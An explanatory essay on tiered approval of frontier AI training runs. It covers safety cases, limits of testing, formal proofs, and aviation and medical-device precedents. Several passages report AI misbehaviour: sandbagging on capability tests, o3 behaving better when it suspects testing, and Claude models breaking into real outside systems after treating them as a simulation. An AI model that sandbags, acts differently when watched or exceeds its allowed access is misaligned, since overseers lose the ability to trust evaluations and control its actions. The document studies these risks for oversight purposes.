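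A developer could instead hide a large run by spreading it across many small data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, or asking intelligence agencies to find such projects. According to Transformer, a company probably wouldn't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then openly lie to the government about it. That seems plausible for a well-known company, but less so for a secret, state-backed project.

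If runs are sorted by forecast capability instead of compute, developers lose much of the benefit of shrinking them. A developer might then plan a modest main run and save its best methods for afterwards, so later rounds of sorting need to cover models used only inside the company as well as those it releases. A safety buffer doesn't solve the problem either, because developers who know that the high tier effectively starts at 90 will aim for 89.

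## Can the evidence for the highest tiers be produced?

Developers can produce fairly good evidence for the lowest tiers, but nobody yet knows how to produce evidence as strong as some proposals require for the highest. Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is incapable, and the remaining arguments are much harder to support.

### Arguments that wear out

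Most catastrophes take several difficult steps, which makes an inability argument relatively easy to support. To shut down a power grid, for example, a gang has to get into the network, learn how the control systems work, stay hidden, and cause damage that engineers can't quickly repair. If the gang lacks the skill for one of these steps and the model can't supply it, the attack fails, however much the model helps with the others. If the model still fails at that step when testers give it hints and extra attempts, the developer has some margin for error.

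Once the model can supply every skill a gang lacks, the developer has to show that something else will stop each gang, whichever route it takes, and a single overlooked route makes that claim false.

The tests also become less reliable as models become more capable, because a sufficiently capable model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A weak model probably couldn't do this convincingly, so its poor score is better evidence of inability than the same score from a strong model.

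*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of what could replace inability arguments. One option is containment, which means restrictions that would prevent a disaster even if the model tried to cause one, and another is a trustworthiness argument, which holds that the model could do the harm but won't. For AI much more capable than people, the paper suggests that developers might eventually defer to AI advisers that had earned enough trust. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment already includes a review by Claude. Deferring to such a review would be circular unless someone had first shown that the reviewing model was trustworthy.

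Trustworthiness arguments require a model to study, which creates an extra problem for a body that approves training runs. Before a run, the developer can argue only that its training method has produced well-behaved models so far. It can't yet know whether the method will work on a more capable one.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how quickly inability arguments can weaken. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. By the following spring, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were so easy for Claude Opus 4.6 that they were no longer informative. The case that this model couldn't automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk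 Report*. METR did not think this adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's separate sabotage case still relied partly on limits to the model's ability to hide its goals, reason opaquely and plan far ahead (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)).

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned goals. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they gave much less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a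 higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The verdict is still worrying for anyone designing tiers. If limited capability is the main reason to believe that today's models are safe, that reason might not hold for the next model, even if nothing else goes wrong. The developer would then need other evidence of safety, which METR doesn't think it has.

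### Small doubts in a long argument

A safety case for a capable model usually depends on many claims all being true. Barrett and colleagues worked out how this affects confidence, using a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks.

The developer in the example claims that it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To do so, it must detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and switch the model off within another day. Each of these three claims needs evidence and an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. The developer also has to assume that the three claims together are enough, which brings the total to seven parts.

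If the parts are independent and the developer has the same confidence p in each, its confidence in the whole is p × p × p and so on, seven times. To reach 95% overall, it needs

p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.9927.

Barrett and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts. Each part has a doubt of 1 − p, and the seven doubts together must come to no more than 5%:

7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.9929.

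Both methods therefore require about 99.3% confidence in every part. That would be hard to justify even for one part, such as the claim that a company will spot every new kind of cyberattack within a day. In another example, Barrett and colleagues gave the three pieces of evidence confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% and allowed for some doubt about the assumptions. Multiplying the confidences left about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim, and adding up the doubts left none.

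The multiplication assumes that the three tasks are independent, which is doubtful because the same staff and budget might be behind all of them. In an argument where every part must be true, dependence can reduce the confidence needed in each part. If the seven parts were always either all true or all false, 95% confidence in each would give 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the adding method, but that method doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. A developer with 99.29% confidence in each part therefore has at least 95% confidence overall, however the parts are connected.

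A complete safety case is much longer. If it has 100 independent parts, with 99.27% confidence in each, overall confidence falls to about 48%. If the developer instead adds up the doubts about each part, reaching 99% overall confidence would allow a doubt of only 1 in 10,000 per part.

The calculation also gives a developer who spells out more assumptions a lower score than one who leaves them unstated. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who devised the underlying method, allow assessors to raise the score to reward a careful argument. They also advise using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems. That advice is awkward for a tiered scheme, because it discourages relying on the calculation at the highest tiers, where the scheme requires the most confidence.

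### More than one reason to believe a claim

Developers can improve these figures by finding several separate arguments for the same claim, so that the claim still has support if one fails. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, both will fail only 1% of the time.

Combining arguments helps less when they share a weakness. Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, which includes a 5% chance that the model has been fooling its testers, which would ruin both. If their other mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both fail is about 5.3%. Adding more arguments that depend on the same tests can't bring it below 5%.

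Anthropic's August 2026 report combines arguments in roughly this way. It gives four reasons to doubt that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, how Anthropic trained its current models, and what its alignment tests found. Anthropic judges that each reason alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

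That reasoning is sensible if the four arguments have different weaknesses. But Anthropic's evidence that its earlier models were safe presumably comes partly from similar tests. If models can fool those tests, at least two of the four arguments weaken at once. An approving body should therefore ask what could make several arguments fail together, and give little credit for the number of arguments alone.

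### How many tests would be enough?

Testing gives the most straightforward evidence about a failure rate, and statistics puts a firm limit on how much it can show. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

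(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 99% confident that it is below about 4.6/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Perfect trials for 95% confidence | Perfect trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
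| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while making the risk limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many. A single failure also raises the number of trials needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

Automated tests can quite easily provide the evidence for the first few rows, since a company can run a model through millions of short tasks. But for trials with people, if the company pays a skilled team $50,000 per trial to attempt an attack with the model's help, 3,000 trials would cost $150 million and 3 million would cost $150 billion.

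The number of trials needed also depends on what counts as a trial. The high tier for Tern, the imaginary model, allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major cyberattack within a year, and its developer would have to show with 99% confidence that the risk was no higher. The most direct trial is a year of use, but the developer would need about 460,000 of those without a major attack, which nobody can observe. The developer could instead test single attempts by attackers. If it expected 1,000 serious attempts a year, each would need a chance of success below about 1 in 100 million, and showing that would take about 460 million trials with no successful attack. The trials would also have to resemble real attacks, including kinds that nobody has invented yet.

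### What aviation does instead

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. They would need 3 billion flight-hours without a failure to show by testing alone that a system meets the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Flying day and night, 1,000 aircraft would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways round the problem and found none. One idea was to have separate teams write the same program and use a majority vote to override any version that went wrong. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But engineers would have to know that the failures were independent, and testing for such rare joint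 failures takes as long as testing the whole system. They also had good reason to doubt that the failures were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had compared 27 programs written separately from the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by examining how much an observer should learn from a perfect record. Someone who begins with no particular opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer can be much more confident after a short test only if they started out confident, for example because of good design or success with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence was useful,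 but nowhere near enough to support a figure like one in a billion.

Regulators therefore don't require software to be tested against that figure. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers assign each program a level according to the harm its failure could cause. Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, has no objectives to meet. Level D has 26 objectives and level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, has 71. Higher levels also require more thorough tests. Tests at level C must run every statement in the program, and those at level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

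DO-178C is probably the clearest precedent for a standard of evidence that rises with the stakes, and it doesn't assign a probability to software failure. Modern airliners have an excellent safety record, so the method seems to help. But much of the confidence in their safety comes from decades of flights and from what investigators learned from crashes. A body that approved AI models couldn't rely on learning from failures if the first serious one might be irreversible. AI companies may also replace a model before it has built up much of a record, whereas airlines fly the same design for many years.

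The methods don't carry over easily either. Aircraft engineers can trace every part of a program to a written requirement, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside an AI model, so there is no requirement to trace them to. An equivalent standard for AI would have to examine things such as the training data, the company's decisions and the people who made those decisions. Feakins and colleagues favour something like this, with safety cases that cover the whole of development. They also suggest that a safe organisation matters more as systems become more capable, whereas some AI researchers have treated arguments about a company's culture as relevant mainly to weak systems. Evidence of a careful process is useful, but nobody knows how much such a process lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

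The graded levels of IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety systems, are closer to what testing can show. Even the highest level requires only that a safety function that operates when needed fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support that limit with 95% confidence, and engineers can often simulate that many emergencies for a simple shutdown system. For functions that run continuously, the top level covers dangerous failure rates down to 1 in a billion per hour, which raises the same testing problem as in aviation.

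### When the calculation is wrong

Very small probability estimates have another weakness, unrelated to the number of tests. Doubt about a safety claim adds to the risk, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that the chance of a flawed argument can far exceed the tiny probability the argument supports.

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The possible mistake adds a risk of 1 in a million, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the developer's figure. Reducing the calculated risk further would barely change the overall risk.

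One of their examples is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of around 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would play little part in the explosion. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers were excellent physicists working on a well-funded project, and their mistake was in a basic assumption rather than the arithmetic.

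A safety argument for a frontier model probably contains more doubtful assumptions than that one did. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control from people. She thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk even over a period of months, because AI that improves AI research could cause a sudden jump in capability. If the chance of a serious flaw in such an argument is 1 in 20, which seems optimistic, a final figure of 1 in a million deserves very little attention.

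The best response is to look for the flaws. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders attack the safety case itself, as well as the model. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One participant thought the reviewers found it partly because they weren't biased towards showing the system was safe. Cotra would like evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their judgment. But more scrutiny is much more likely to reduce the chance of a flaw from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 than to 1 in a million.

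### Models that recognise the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, which is becoming hard to defend. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and ordinary ones. For a random pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Today's models are much more capable than those in the study.

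A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks it is not being tested.

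METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and disagreed with the company mainly on this point, because a model that recognised the tests could have weakened the whole alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility as a limitation. Cotra raises the related problem that it is hard to tell from published alignment scores whether a company's training improved the model or only taught it to do well on those tests.

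A model can also mistake a real environment for a test, which can be dangerous. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that Anthropic first wrote to Congress that the incidents resulted mainly from the misconfiguration, and later backed away from that letter. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

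A developer needs to know whether its model distinguishes tests from real use, as well as how it behaves. Testers can help by making tests more realistic, monitoring real use, or finding and suppressing signs inside the model that it is treating the situation as a test. But if there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, running 3 million tests instead of 3,000 does not reduce that chance.

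### Could a mathematical proof replace the tests?

A proof covers every case, including those that no tester thought of, which is why the Future of Life Institute's 2023 table required one at its top level. Engineers have proved important properties of real software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 200,000 lines and 20 person-years of work. That labour matters less now that AI systems can write long computer-checked proofs.

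*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how proofs might work for AI. The developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does. Other people could check the result without trusting the developer or the AI.

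The approach looks most promising for narrow tasks. If an AI system writes a program to control a power station, the verifier can ignore the AI and check the program. The physics of the power station is fairly well understood, and engineers can write down which temperatures are too high. A developer could also prove that a particular piece of software obeys a shutdown command, which would satisfy part of the institute's specification.

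It is much harder to prove that a general-purpose model will never help anyone to kill people. The world model would have to include chemistry, computer networks and human behaviour, and the specification would have to distinguish a student's question about viruses from the same question asked by a terrorist. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that nobody can measure the world in enough detail for a proof to hold there. Supporters of such proofs can reply that a rough world model is enough if it allows for its own errors. That seems fair for a power station, but nobody has shown how to build such a model for a whole society.

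The point about flawed arguments also applies here, because even a perfect proof depends on its assumptions. The seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked as its designers described. In 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let programs on many common processors extract secrets through small differences in timing. The proof had never covered timing, so the flaws did not reveal a mistake in it.

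Researchers have also tried to prove things about neural networks by studying how they work inside. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny models that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. The proofs use an understanding of how the models do this, which makes them much shorter than checking every input. But a real network only approximately follows the method that researchers identify, and the small leftover errors add up and weaken the bound. Picking the largest of a few numbers is also far simpler than running a company's research.

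### A standard that nobody can meet

If the top tier requires evidence that nobody can produce, it in effect bans the models in that tier. Whether the ban is temporary depends on what is missing. A developer that needs 460,000 automated trials can buy more computers. One that needs a reliable way to detect hidden goals has to wait for a scientific discovery, although the research problem is known. A developer that has to demonstrate a one in a billion risk for a completely new kind of system may never be able to do so.

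American food law has an example of the last kind. The Delaney Clause of 1958 and a matching rule for dyes barred regulators from approving any additive that caused cancer in people or animals. In the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration tried to approve two dyes for cosmetics anyway, estimating that one carried a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 9 million and the other 1 in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the law allowed no exception for tiny risks, which made the agency's evidence irrelevant even though it was excellent by any ordinary measure.

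Some people who want very strong evidence that advanced AI is safe openly accept that this means a ban for now. Aguirre's 2025 tiers replaced the institute's demand for a proof with an outright prohibition, and Scher and colleagues rejected licensing because they don't think regulators could recognise adequate evidence. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. The consensus condition is a standard of proof, although it doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or what should convince them.

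Dalrymple and colleagues present guaranteed safety as a research programme that could succeed, so they see a demand for guarantees as a reason to fund the work. Miotti and Wasil avoid a ban by accepting broader risk assessments until developers can explain how their models reach conclusions.

If no developer can meet the top standard, it would be better to say openly that the standard amounts to a ban than to present it as achievable. Officials who expected developers to meet it would come under heavy pressure to accept weaker evidence as sufficient, especially if a rival country were moving ahead. Supporters of an open ban would at least have to defend giving up the benefits of the models that nobody builds.

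The alternative is to publish the strongest claim that current evidence can support and decide whether it is good enough. Suppose assessors could show only that a model's yearly chance of killing a million people was no higher than 1 in 1,000. At that limit, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, ten million times the expected deaths that the hypothetical safety case by Buhl and colleagues would allow from an event that kills 1,000. Further tests would not settle whether to train such a model, so officials would have to accept the larger risk or refuse the training run.

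## How do medical device classes work, and did countries agree on them?

American law has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976, and the makers of higher-class devices are supposed to supply more evidence before they sell them. Congress passed the law after several devices injured patients, including the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive introduced in 1970 that caused serious infections and a few deaths. Before the law passed, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no control over which new devices entered the market, according to the US Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996).

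### What puts a device in each class

Class I covers simple products such as elastic bandages. Their makers follow "general controls", which are basic rules about labelling, manufacturing and reporting injuries. Class II covers devices for which those rules aren't enough but officials know what else to require. These extra requirements, called "special controls", can include performance standards, patient registries and monitoring after sale.

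Class III is for devices such as pacemakers that support life, are very important to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk. Under the US Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a device belongs in Class III only if there is too little information to be sure that general and special controls would make it safe. The maker then needs premarket approval (PMA), which usually involves testing the device on patients.

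A device's class therefore depends on how well its risks are understood as well as how dangerous it is. A fairly dangerous device can be in Class II if engineers understand its risks well enough to control them. A poorly understood device can be in Class I if it doesn't support life and seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

A new device that doesn't resemble anything on the market starts in Class III. Its maker can file a De Novo request to move it to a lower class by showing that general or special controls would be enough. This is much like putting a training run in its highest plausible tier until someone shows it belongs in a lower one.

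### Does the standard rise, or only the evidence?

Devices in all three classes must meet the same legal standard, a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. For a bandage, general controls are legally sufficient to provide this assurance, but the maker of a new heart valve must demonstrate it with evidence about that particular valve.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, as long as people use it as intended. Valid evidence ranges from controlled trials to well-documented case histories, but excludes isolated reports and unsupported opinions. The FDA can ask for more or less evidence depending on the device, its warnings and how much experience doctors have with it. The regulation gives no figure for the risk limit or the confidence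 required.

So the standard stays fixed, as in the English child protection cases, and the evidence needed to meet it varies. But device regulators also weigh benefits, so they can approve something very dangerous if the alternative is worse. A high risk of stroke would be unacceptable in a hearing aid, but it may be worth taking with an artificial heart if the patient would otherwise die within weeks.

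The FDA sometimes accepts more uncertainty as well as more risk. In 2019 it finalised guidance on when reviewers can accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale (Mulero, 2019, *When FDA Can Accept Greater Premarket Uncertainty for Medical Devices*). The examples in FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* include devices for small groups of patients and "breakthrough" devices, which are for life-threatening or irreversibly disabling conditions. Many of these are in Class III, so the FDA may require less confidence for some of the riskiest devices than for ordinary ones.

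That is reasonable when a dying patient chooses to take the risk. It is much harder to justify for a frontier AI model, because most of the people the model could harm would have no say in the decision.

### Clearance by comparison

Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification named after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, but doesn't have to prove that the device is safe.

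The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different, the maker must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. A device that passes goes into the predicate's class, and one that fails goes into Class III, as FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains.

The table compares the three routes. The review hours come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the standard fees from RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, and the number of devices from Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report Medical Device Regulatory Activities*.

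| | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average FDA review time, fiscal 2025 | 104 hours | 717 hours | 2,077 hours |
| Standard fee, fiscal 2027 | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
| Devices authorised in 2025 | 3,238 | 27 | 41 |

A PMA takes 20 times as many review hours as a 510(k) and costs 22 times as much in fees. The ratio of hours used to be higher. In *Lohr*, the Supreme Court cited figures from 1987 of 1,200 hours for a PMA and 20 for a 510(k), or 60 to 1. Since then, the review time for a 510(k) has grown about fivefold, while that for a PMA has less than doubled.

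The difference is smaller for the makers. PMA applications from fiscal 2023 took an average of 302 days and 510(k) applications took 127, including the time the FDA spent waiting for answers. Josh Makower and colleagues surveyed about 200 companies in 2010, with support from industry groups, and found that bringing a PMA device from concept to approval cost about $94 million on average, compared with $31 million for a 510(k) device. The companies had an interest in making regulation look expensive, but even this ratio of about 3 to 1 is far below the ratio of review hours. An AI regulator that judged the difference between tiers by its own workload could greatly overestimate how much harder the top tier was for developers.

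*Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) found that 67% of devices entering the market were exempt from any review beforehand, about a third went through the 510(k) process, and only 1% went through premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route.

### How Class III devices avoided Class III evidence

Congress couldn't take every existing pacemaker off the market while the FDA reviewed it, so devices sold before 1976 could stay until the agency asked for a premarket approval application (PMA). Congress also let in new devices, even in Class III, through the 510(k) process if they were equivalent to the old ones, because giving the existing makers a monopoly in the meantime would have been unfair. It intended this as a stopgap.

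The FDA couldn't keep up with the PMAs, and the exception became the normal route. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced since the law passed had entered the market as equivalents. According to a 1990 House report, 80% of new Class III devices used this route.

One of them was a wire that carried signals from a Medtronic pacemaker to the heart. Medtronic notified the FDA in October 1982, and the agency cleared the wire by the end of November but told the company not to treat this as an endorsement of its safety. Lora Lohr received one of the wires in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the wire was the likely cause.

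Congress tried to reduce this use of the 510(k) process in 1990. But the same law also allowed makers to compare a new device with one that had entered the market after 1976, so a device could now qualify through a chain of equivalent devices.

Small differences can add up over such a chain. Suppose the first device fails in 1% of patients, and each new version fails 10% more often than the one before. The tenth new version would fail in about 2.6% of patients. Nobody is likely to notice any single increase, because a trial would need around 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.0% and 1.1%.

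An AI developer could similarly argue that its next model had much the same training as the last approved one and is only slightly more capable. After several rounds, the approving body might have accepted a model that it would never have approved in one step. It could prevent this by comparing every model with a fixed standard instead of with the previous model.

### The metal hip

The best-known failure of the 510(k) process is probably DePuy's ASR XL, a replacement hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, which the FDA cleared in 2005. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III. But companies had sold them before 1976 and the FDA had never required PMAs for them, so DePuy needed only a 510(k) and didn't have to run a clinical trial before selling the ASR XL.

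The hips shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue in some patients. DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related hip in 2010, after British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of these hips worldwide.

Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced the ASR XL's chain of equivalence through 95 earlier devices and more than 50 years. The chain began with metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. The FDA had put the new hip in the right class but didn't get the evidence that the class was supposed to require.

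### The Institute of Medicine's criticism

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser on health policy, to review the 510(k) process. Its committee reported in 2011 that a finding of equivalence is weak evidence of safety unless somebody has checked that the predicate is safe. Most predicates had never been checked. When the FDA first sorted the older devices into classes, its expert panels considered the risks of each type of device but didn't evaluate individual products.

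Special controls were supposed to provide the assurance in Class II, but the FDA had never written them for the vast majority of device types, so comparison with a predicate was usually the only check. The committee concluded that this comparison could not be modified to make it a test of safety, and recommended replacing it.

The committee didn't think that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and it was somewhat reassured that doctors had used many of the older devices for decades. But it also found that the data collected after devices were sold were too poor to show much about how safe they were, so the lack of a visible crisis is fairly weak evidence of safety.

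Both the FDA and the industry disagreed with the recommendation, as FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, wanted to keep the process and improve it. A law journal article on the FDA Law Blog defends equivalence as efficient, predictable and adaptable. That's a good argument for small changes to well-understood products, since it would be wasteful, and perhaps unethical, to run a new clinical trial for every syringe with a slightly different handle. The argument is much weaker when nobody ever tested the first device in the chain.

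The FDA kept the process but has since closed some of the gaps. In 2016 it required PMAs for metal-on-metal total hips, six years after the recall and 40 years after Congress created the temporary exception. Since 2019, makers of some familiar devices have been able to meet performance criteria set by the FDA instead of testing their product against a predicate. Congress also changed the De Novo route in 2012 so that makers could apply without first failing a 510(k).

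### Three classes or four?

In 1992 regulators and companies from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan and Australia set up the Global Harmonization Task Force to make their rules more alike. It recommended four classes, from A for low-risk products such as bandages to D for high-risk products such as heart valves. In 2011 regulators created a successor, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF).

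The EU, Canada, Japan and Australia all have four main classes. The United States helped to write the four-class model but kept its own three classes, and China, which joined the IMDRF later, also has three. All of them agree that riskier devices need closer review, but they divide the devices differently and don't have the same requirements for each class.

In the EU, the classes are I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers can declare for themselves that most Class I devices meet the rules. For higher classes, they need a certificate from a notified body, an often private testing organisation that a government has authorised to check devices.

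Japan gives each type of device a standard name and a class. Makers of Class I devices only have to notify the authorities. Many Class II devices need a certificate from an approved private body, while most devices in Classes III and IV need government approval. In China, a domestic maker files Class I devices with its city government, and registers Class II devices with its province and Class III devices with the national regulator.

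Regulators can disagree about how dangerous the same product is. In 2005 the EU moved replacement hips, knees and shoulders from Class IIb to Class III, but the United States has left many conventional hips in Class II.

### One eye test in several countries

Software is harder to classify than hip implants because it rarely touches the patient, and its danger depends on how people use its results. One example is a program that checks retinal photographs of people with diabetes for a disease that can cause blindness.

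The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a framework for software used as a medical device in 2014. It gives each program a category from I to IV, depending on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the medical decision relies on the program.

| | Treats or diagnoses | Guides treatment or further tests | Only informs the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical condition | IV | III | II |
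| Serious condition | III | II | I |
| Non-serious condition | II | I | I |

The framework counts a condition as serious if prompt treatment matters for preventing irreversible harm. The eye program makes a diagnosis, so it would be in category III. But the framework isn't binding, and each country applies its own rules.

| Place | Likely class | What the maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | II, the middle class | De Novo for the first such program, 510(k) for similar ones |
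| European Union | IIb, or possibly III | A certificate from a notified body |
| Japan | Probably II or III of four | A certificate or government approval |
| China | III, the top class | Approval from the national regulator |

The American entry is based on a real product, IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients. The agency also wrote special controls that require clinical data from later programs of the same type. Two years later, a rival program used IDx-DR as its predicate. This chain of predicates is much sounder than the one behind the metal hip, because the first device was tested in a trial and each later one must also supply clinical data.

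China approved its first programs of this kind in 2020, in Class III, the top class. Its guidance puts AI software in that class if the software helps doctors make decisions and uses an algorithm without an established safety record. Chinese regulators generally expected clinical trials for such programs too, so regulators in the two countries may have wanted similar evidence despite using different classes.

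In the EU, the class depends on how one reads Rule 11, the rule for medical software. Software that helps with diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Blindness is irreversible, so the wording seems to put software that could lead to it in Class III. But official EU guidance matches Rule 11 to the IMDRF categories, and its table gives Class IIb.

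### The EU reconsiders Rule 11

Rule 11 moved a lot of software into higher classes when it took effect in 2021. As currently written, it leaves virtually no medical software in Class I, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The European Commission found in an evaluation that its device rules had caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices, according to a briefing for the European Parliament (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). In December 2025, the Commission proposed changes, including a new version of Rule 11.

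Lawyers have disagreed about how much the new version would change. In *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects some software to move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal, in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical software to remain in at least Class IIa. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that a Commission official presented the changes partly as a clarification.

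The risks of this software had not obviously changed much between 2021 and 2025, but the Commission had learned more about the cost of the stricter classes. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure to move its cut-offs once companies had begun paying to comply with them.

### How often do regulators disagree?

The ideal study of agreement between countries would give regulators in several of them the same set of devices and count how often they chose equivalent classes, but such studies seem to be rare.

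In 2021, Urs Muehlematter, Paola Daniore and Kerstin Vokinger compared medical devices using AI or machine learning that had been approved in the United States and Europe since 2015. They found 222 in the United States and 240 in Europe, with few in the high-risk classes. Of the 124 devices approved in both places, 80 were approved in Europe first. The researchers suggested that less rigorous European review might be one reason. However, approval dates also depend on where a company chooses to apply first, so they are only indirect evidence of how the standards differ.

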